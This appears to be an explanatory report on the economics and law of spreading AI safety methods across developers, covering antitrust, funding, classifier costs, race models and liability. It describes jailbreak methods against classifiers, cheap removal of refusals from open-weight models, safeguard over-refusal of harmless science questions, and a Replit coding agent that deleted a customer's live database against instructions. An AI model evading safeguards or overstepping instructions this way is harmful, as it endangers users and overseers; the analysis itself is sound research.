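The exchange shows that fierce rivals can work together, but they risked revealing few secrets. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out that the companies tested only models they had already released to the public, so it was too late to fix any problems before launch.

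The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023, is a more permanent channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in models and dangerous new abilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the published terms do not appear to include methods for dealing with those abilities. A member might therefore learn of a danger but not how a rival deals with it. Smaller companies, which have fewer researchers, are not members.

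By September 2026 the three leading developers were also talking directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the talks to airlines cooperating on safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks were about a new standards body and began before Amodei publicly called for coordination. The talks are weak evidence of sharing, but they suggest that the companies see a common interest.

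### Does competition law get in the way?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the "rule of reason". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* applies these rules to AI developers and finds that most research cooperation would probably be lawful.

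| What developers might do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Pause work independently | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Test each other's models or share reports of accidents | Probably low |
| Tell each other about prices or release dates | High |
| Promise a shared auditor to pause if any member's model fails a test | Uncertain |
| Agree with each other to pause | High |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

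A joint pause is risky because it restricts output, and a good motive may not protect it legally. In 1978, engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected the defence.

A company's lawyers can see legal risk even in lawful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes fear of antitrust law as a central reason that developers do not work together more. Its main example is distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and could identify those responsible more easily by comparing suspicious accounts. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to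 identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

People who helped develop a law on the subject wrote the article, so they have a stake in its argument. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Both views could be right if they refer to different activities, since comparing test results is much safer under antitrust law than agreeing to delay a product. Antitrust law also cannot explain why a developer leaves a method unpublished, because a company that decides by itself to publish has not made an agreement with anyone.

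#### Safe harbours

A 1993 US law already protects some cooperation between companies. It applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. The law covers companies that sign a contract and notify the government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but Just Security argues that fast-moving researchers will seldom want a formal contract.

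Cybersecurity is a closer precedent. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Private parties could still sue, and 20 months later Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

General guidance has since become scarcer. In 2000 the agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. One zone covered research collaborations that faced at least three independent rivals. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for ideas about a replacement on 23 February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

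In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption for AI in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies exchange information and help each other with severe risks such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft by China or Russia. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. In court they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a judge to stop an agreement likely to increase those risks overall.

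The bill's protection would not cover many safety methods. For example, companies that compared ways to prevent fake intimate images would still be under the ordinary rules.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, though, Claims Journal said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing in 2026. Companies had also sought a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration responded with hostility.

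The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled a group of antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competition. That danger is greatest for joint delays, which would protect the leading companies' sales if smaller rivals also had to wait, and much smaller for research the companies publish, which newcomers can use too.

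### Paying for methods without owning them

Governments and charities can pay for methods that no company could profit from, much as public experiment stations bred corn for regions that seed companies neglected. The simplest way is a grant. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million programme for research on safe AI systems. In 2025 Britain's AISI announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners. Grants suit early research, when nobody knows what will work, but the funder pays even if the project fails.

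With a prize, the funder pays only for success. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and in August 2025 it awarded the winning team $4 million. DARPA also had the finalists release their systems for anyone to use. Combining a prize with open release gets around Arrow's problem, because the inventor earns a reward and users pay nothing. But competitors must first cover much of their own costs, and the organiser has to define success in advance.

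An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that does not exist yet, or exists only in small amounts. Governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to such a promise for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries, where manufacturers had expected too few paying customers. A government could make a similar offer for a reliable way to detect hidden sabotage in a model. The specification would be difficult to write, because a developer might pass a test for sabotage without having solved the problem, whereas doctors can check whether a vaccine works by counting cases of pneumonia.

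Public bodies also give away finished tools. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, so small developers no longer have to build their own. Companies do the same when it suits their business. Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content, and the free filter makes its open-weight models more attractive to other businesses.

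Some firms avoid Arrow's problem by selling safeguards as a service, such as running a filter or attacking a customer's system to find its weaknesses, and keeping the method secret. Under Teece's theory, small specialists would still struggle against companies with large sales forces, and several have sold themselves to such companies. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. The specialists' customers are mostly businesses that use AI, so this market may do little to change how the leading developers train their models.

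### Free certificates for websites

Encryption on the web shows how a security practice can spread when someone removes its cost. A website that uses HTTPS encrypts the pages it sends, so people on the same network can't read or alter them. The site needs a certificate that confirms its identity to the browser. Before 2015, most owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Many small sites did not bother, since much of the benefit went to their visitors.

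Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service whose backers include Mozilla and Cisco, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates for free. A program on the website's server automatically proves that it controls the site, for example by posting a file that Let's Encrypt specifies, then installs the certificate and renews it every few months.

| Date | Share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS |
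|---|---|
| December 2015 | about 40% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

By February 2020, Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites with 13 staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

Let's Encrypt's free certificates helped HTTPS spread, but so did pressure from Google on sites that didn't use it. HTTPS was already spreading before 2015, and Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. In January 2017 its Chrome browser started to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages.

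We can't tell from the figures which mattered more. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the slope is about 0.5 per year up to June 2017 and 0.4 afterwards, so the broader warning produced no obvious jump. It may still have persuaded site owners who would otherwise have ignored a free certificate. Page loads also give most weight to popular sites, many of which could easily afford to pay for a certificate, so the table probably understates how much Let's Encrypt helped small sites.

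AI safety methods will often be harder to spread this way, because many are expensive to run even when the tool is free. HTTPS, by contrast, costs a website almost nothing once a program renews the certificate automatically.

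## What stops a developer from using a method it already knows?

A developer can read about a safety technique with little effort, but using it takes computing power, skilled staff and time, and can make the product worse. The economist Edwin Mansfield, who compared diffusion to an infection, also measured how such burdens slowed the spread of techniques in older industries. In 1961 he traced 12 inventions, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine, through large American companies in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, half the companies had an invention about eight years after its first use, but the time ranged from less than one year to 15.

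Mansfield fitted a logistic curve to each invention and estimated what determined its slope:

slope = industry constant + 0.53π − 0.027S

Here π measures profitability as the payback period that companies normally demanded divided by the invention's own payback period. An invention that pays for itself twice as fast as required has a π of 2. S is the initial investment as a percentage of a typical company's assets. If a technique with a π of 1 has a slope of 0.5, adoption takes eight years to rise from 12% to 88% of the ceiling. Raising π to 2 shortens this to about four years.

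The formula fitted almost perfectly, but Mansfield estimated six numbers from only 12 cases, so the close fit is limited evidence for it. The direction of the result is still useful. Costlier and less profitable techniques spread more slowly, and a safety technique that saves its user nothing has a profitability (π) of zero.

### Safety cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for its constitutional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers that could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with.

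Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing use and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The next version, described in January 2026, adds about 1% to computing use and refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial.

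*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need. The old system checked requests and answers separately. Anthropic first replaced it with one classifier that read both sides of the conversation, which made attacks harder but took 50% more compute. It then had a smaller classifier read everything and pass only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Finally, it replaced the small classifier with a "probe", a simple formula that takes almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model already computes while writing its answer.

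| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system needs much less computation, but how far refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original rate of 0.38%. In the table, the old system's refusal rate is only 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and adding the probe slightly increased refusals.

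Averages also understate the burden on some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of those from a graduate-level test. A professional chemist would therefore find the safeguard much more annoying than the average user would. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes but cost more to run.

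The drawbacks grew again when Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. It passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and a weaker answer is better than a refusal. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from its strongest models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, which may deter companies with confidential material.

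In September 2026 Anthropic released one new model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for approved users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), compares their scores on 66 difficult tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

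Falling costs can be a reason to delay. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that companies may sensibly put off buying a new technology if they expect a better version soon. A developer that skipped the 2025 classifiers and adopted the 2026 design would have avoided most of the computing cost, but would have had weaker protection for a year.

### Know-how that papers leave out

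Mansfield also found, in a 1985 survey of 100 American companies, that detailed information about a new product or process usually reached rivals within about a year. But copying still took substantial time and money. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the inventor and took about 70% as long. In roughly one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original invention. The inventors in those cases often had know-how, gained from long experience with similar products, that their patents did not reveal.

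The classifier paper shows how much a method's performance can depend on details. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's readings over 16 consecutive pieces of text, so that one misleading word would not trigger it. They also changed the training to give most weight to the passages that looked most harmful. The probe missed the most attacks when they left out both steps. They published both steps, but a rival would still have to write its own rules, generate training data, and pay people to attack the system. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version alone.

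The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company needs related knowledge of its own to recognise, absorb and apply useful outside ideas. They called this ability "absorptive capacity" and suggested that companies do research partly to acquire it. A developer with no alignment researchers may therefore struggle to use a published alignment method, or even to tell which papers deserve its attention.

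The difficulty of implementing a method probably holds back small developers more than OpenAI or Google, which can assign a team to any method. Simplifying the method makes it easier to adopt. Direct preference optimisation, developed at Stanford, did this for training on human preferences. People also take know-how with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had helped write the 2017 paper on human preferences.

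### Refitting to each new model

Developers may have to refit a safeguard to each new model, much as breeders had to adapt hybrid corn to each region. A probe reads the internal activations of one model. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probes on Claude Sonnet 4, then used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that only reads text is easier to transfer, but the developer still has to decide what it should block, and the answer changes as models become more capable.

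The biology safeguards on Fable 5 show how long it can take to put a known method into practice. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions because it had not yet built a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often after these changes.

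Less than four weeks after that update, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The new model was better at hacking, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around cybersecurity and accepted that this would block some harmless work. Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

Haste also affected the design of the safeguards. Visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some that users could not see. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later apologised and warned that making these safeguards visible would mean more false alarms for a while.

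### Doubt about whether a method works

A developer can measure a safeguard's drawbacks within days but may never know how much harm it prevented. Testing is of limited help because serious failures are rare. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

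In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, according to paddo, attackers failed against all 2,826 answers that came from the model itself. By the same arithmetic, this rules out a failure rate above roughly 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the test, and real attackers look for new ones. All the successful attacks came through the older model, to which the safeguards had sent 64% of requests. The classifier spotted suspicious requests as intended, but it passed them to a model that was easier to attack.

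Independent checks would reduce doubt about whether a method works, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only Navaie classified the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so readers at other companies learn why a method might fail but not whether it works outside the inventor's experiments.

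Developers sometimes use doubt about a method as an excuse, but the doubt can be reasonable. Anthropic's first classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks, yet its researchers later found two general ways past them. One was to scatter fragments of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. No one in the paid testing programme found an attack on the two-stage version without the probe that worked on every target question, but outside experts with automated tools did.

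### Benefits that customers cannot see

Customers will pay for safety only if they can recognise it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. A developer therefore cannot easily recover its spending on safety by charging more. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

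The problem is worse when customers see a safety method's drawbacks but not its benefits. Someone choosing between Fable 5.1 and a rival can compare benchmark scores and will notice if a question about laboratory results gets a weaker answer, but will never see the attack that a classifier stopped on another user's account. Airlines have the same problem, but regulators certify aircraft and investigators publish crash reports, so passengers do not need to judge the aircraft's software themselves.

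### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a separate classifier like Anthropic's, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The retrained model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

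This gives the developer a weak reason to pay for such safeguards. The safeguards do little against a determined criminal, but they still protect people who use the model unmodified, including businesses that do not want their chatbot to say something vile.

A different kind of safeguard may survive longer. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data before training a model, so that it never learned the material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The model resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about such threats, and was not noticeably worse at other tasks. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a user's request. The researchers tested models of 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. A developer also has to filter the data before the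 expensive part of training, so it cannot add this protection to a model it has already built.

### Does competition slow adoption?

A developer with the resources to adopt a safety method may still fear what its rivals will do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this fear, in which developers race to build the first very powerful AI.

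In one model of an AI race, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in ability decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

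In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those victories are now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

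Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

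| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. Less intuitively, so does more information about each team's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI developers publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products, so they are closer to the case where every team knows how capable the others are than to the safest case, where no team knows even its own position.

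*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found more unsafe choices among players who were behind, which offers some support for the idea that weaker competitors gamble. But an experimental game leaves out much that matters to a company, such as lawsuits and the opinions of its staff.

#### A race that nobody wants to win

In the 2013 model, the worst a team can do is receive nothing, so entering the race never looks like a mistake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that companies may race even when winning has a negative expected value. In its model, companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety.

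A company might stay in the race to build AGI even if it expects winning to leave it worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every company 200. If the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins, the winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But a company that quits expects to lose 80, because its rivals might still cause a catastrophe. If it stays and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose only 65, so it stays unless leaving would make the race much safer.

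Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that winning the race to AGI has a positive expected value only if the number of companies is below a critical number. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the chance of catastrophe when there are fewer companies than that same number and increase it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a market with only a few developers, because each would have less to spend on safety.

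Splitting the same total resources among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous. In the 2013 model, by contrast, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

The 2026 paper also finds that a company that credibly commits to more safety can lead competitors to slow down as well, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work. Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may support regulation for the same reason, since common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

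#### How much the models can explain

Both models assume a large prize for finishing first, but Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line. In a race to stay ahead, a company has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed when it has a comfortable lead than when its rivals are close.

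Neither model has been fitted to the behaviour of real developers, and the evidence from that behaviour is mixed. Leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, which is the clearest sign of a race. But Anthropic's hurry to release Fable 5 led it to block too much rather than too little. A developer in a hurry can choose a crude safeguard instead of none, if customers will tolerate the false alarms.

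### Reliability sells

Competition can also speed up adoption, because business customers want AI that does its job without causing damage. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third of all respondents reported consequences of inaccurate output.

A public complaint can get a developer to act quickly. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. Lemkin described the incident online, and within days Replit announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a standard precaution that software engineers had known for decades. It also began work on a mode in which the agent could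 plan without changing any code.

Training a model to report honestly on its work is an alignment method, and developers also advertise the results. According to paddo, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it told programmers that the model was better at reporting when it was stuck.

Customer pressure has limits. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of businesses building on AI models had switched supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. A developer may lose few customers over a fault, especially if its rivals' models have similar faults. Businesses also care mainly about harm to themselves. Lemkin noticed at once that his database was missing, but a business would have no such reason to notice that its supplier hadn't tested whether a model would help with biological weapons.

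Competition thus pushes in two directions, depending on the technique. These are rough judgements:

| Technique | Effect on sales | Effect on release date | Likely result of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training agents to admit failure | Raises them | Small | Faster adoption |
| Protecting agents from hidden instructions in web pages | Raises them, mostly among businesses | Small | Faster adoption |
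| Classifiers against weapons requests | Lowers them slightly | Small for a crude version, weeks or months for a precise one | Slower adoption, unless the cost is very low |
| Long tests for rare, severe dangers | Almost none | Delays it | Slower adoption |

The race models fit the last two rows better than the first two. In these models, safety is always a disadvantage to the team that provides it, but a more reliable agent can help its developer win.

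### Can new safety methods make things worse?

Some advocates of regulation argue that new safety research could increase the danger if no law requires developers to use it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers with better models improve faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own AI for research.
2. Developers with higher safety standards move more slowly.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
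4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt new safety methods and reckless ones do not.

If only careful companies adopted new safety methods that slow development, they would fall further behind with each one, and a reckless company would end up with the most powerful AI.

The fourth premise fits the uneven adoption seen so far, and the third is nearly true by definition. The second is weaker. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest safety grade in 2026, and in June of that year Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led nearly every benchmark it had tested, so caution had evidently not left the company far behind. But caution may be easier for a company that is already ahead, and one with a smaller lead might fall behind if it were equally cautious.

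Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much the method reduces the cautious company's chance of leading. Suppose the leading company determines the risk, and a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead. The reckless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The cautious one has a 3% chance, which a new method would cut to 1%. The overall risk is 6.5% without the method, and adopting it lowers that risk unless the cautious company's chance of leading drops from 50% to below about 39%. A method that requires a year's delay might cause a drop that large, but one that adds 1% to computing costs almost certainly would not.

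Some safety research adds to the burden of being careful by showing that developers need a new precaution, while other research makes an existing precaution less burdensome. For example, with a fixed number of chips, a developer using Anthropic's 2025 classifiers could answer about 19% fewer requests than one without them. With the 2026 version, the loss is about 1%. The newer version puts a cautious developer at less of a disadvantage and makes it easier for a less cautious one to adopt the safeguard too.

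The race model gives the same answer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that when μ is higher, a team gives up a smaller proportion of its score for the same safety. Cheaper safety works in the same way. If a unit of safety costs k points of score instead of 1, the condition becomes

s = μ/(ken)

so halving k doubles the safety that every team chooses, up to the maximum of 1. With maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. This assumes that every team can use the cheaper method, which is a reason to publish it.

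Making safety methods less burdensome does not always lead to more safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, explains in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that less burdensome methods help most when a developer is willing to give up a certain amount of usefulness and wants the most safety it can get in return. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, worried staff or the public may instead choose whatever measure pleases them, even if a better one is less burdensome. Redwood thinks both situations will occur.

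Better methods may also fail to stop a race that has already begun. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both may pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race if it is far ahead. Even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can, racing remains a stable outcome, because neither gains by stopping alone.

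## Does liability for harm make developers adopt safety methods?

When a court orders a developer to compensate its victims, the developer bears their losses. In the earlier example of four developers, each would adopt the method once it had to bear 30% of the public's losses. Whether courts can make a developer bear that much depends on the legal rule, what victims can prove and whether the developer can pay.

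### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Negligence is the more common rule (Shavell, 2005, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Suppose a safety method costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would do $100 million of harm to other people.

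| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the method | Expected yearly cost with the method |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million in damages | $2 million + $1 million in damages |
| Negligence, if courts expect the method | $5 million in damages | $2 million |

The developer adopts the method under either liability rule, but it has a stronger reason to do so under negligence, because adopting the method frees it from all damages. Under strict liability, it still pays for accidents the method fails to prevent.

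Strict liability also discourages developers from running systems that cost more, including harm to others, than they earn. Suppose the developer earns $2.5 million a year from the system before paying for the method. Under negligence, it would make a profit of $0.5 million after paying for it and keep the system running, although the remaining risk costs other people $1 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $0.5 million and shut the system down. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe. A judge can find out whether a developer had a monitoring system, but not easily how attentively the staff read its alerts.

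Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. Chatbots are now common, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, so a court's decision might depend on which activity it considers. American manufacturers are also strictly liable for defective products, but if the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test.

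### The tugs without radios

A developer accused of negligence for not using a safety method might reply that its rivals do not use it either. A shipping case shows why this defence can fail. In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. They ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its tow.

The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of stronger winds. Four other tows heading north took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The master of the first had heard the morning forecast, and the others went in partly because he did. The Montrose and the Hooper sailed on. Their masters had brought their own radios, but neither set worked.

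In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the tugs in the case were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand acknowledged that only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. But he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires.

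This was an easy case for requiring something new. A good radio was cheap and reliable, and the other tows had shown what careful masters did with the forecast. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the evening one. The trial judge had also called the use of radios almost universal, because so many masters brought their own.

An AI safety method could meet the same test if one developer had shown that it worked at low cost. Anthropic's newer classifiers would be a stronger candidate than the 2025 version because they need far less computing power. The victim would still have to show that the method would probably have prevented the harm.

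Hand later turned this reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause. If a precaution only reduces the risk, economists use the reduction in probability for P. In the example above, the method costs $2 million and prevents an expected loss of 4% × $100 million, or $4 million, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If an accident did only $40 million of harm, the method would prevent $1.6 million of expected loss and the developer could reasonably do without it.

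To apply the Hand formula, a court must estimate the probability of harm, which is easier for barge accidents than for a new kind of AI accident. A published standard can help by giving the court a benchmark for due care.

### Harms that liability does not reach

#### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it cost only $30,000, and may take too little care. Applied to the developer with the $2 million method, this gives the following results:

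| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4 million | $5 million | Under both rules |
| $45 million | $1.8 million | $2.25 million | Only under negligence |
| $30 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Under neither |

Negligence works better for the middle developer because adopting the method removes its whole liability, not just four-fifths of it. (The table ignores the small effect of the method's cost on the developer's assets.)

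The leading AI developers can pay $100 million, but a catastrophe could cost far more. If a developer with $200 billion to lose caused $1 trillion of harm, it would bear at most 20% of the loss. That is less than the 30% share at which developers in the earlier example adopted the method.

Companies can also structure their business so that they would lose little in a lawsuit. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly leave a risky product to a small partner with few assets.

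#### Harm that is hard to trace

If only one victim in five can identify the responsible company and prove the case, the developer expects to pay a fifth of the damages. In the example, the method would then save the developer $0.8 million under strict liability and $1 million under negligence, so the developer would not spend $2 million on it under either rule. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by five, but they would need to know how many cases never reached them.

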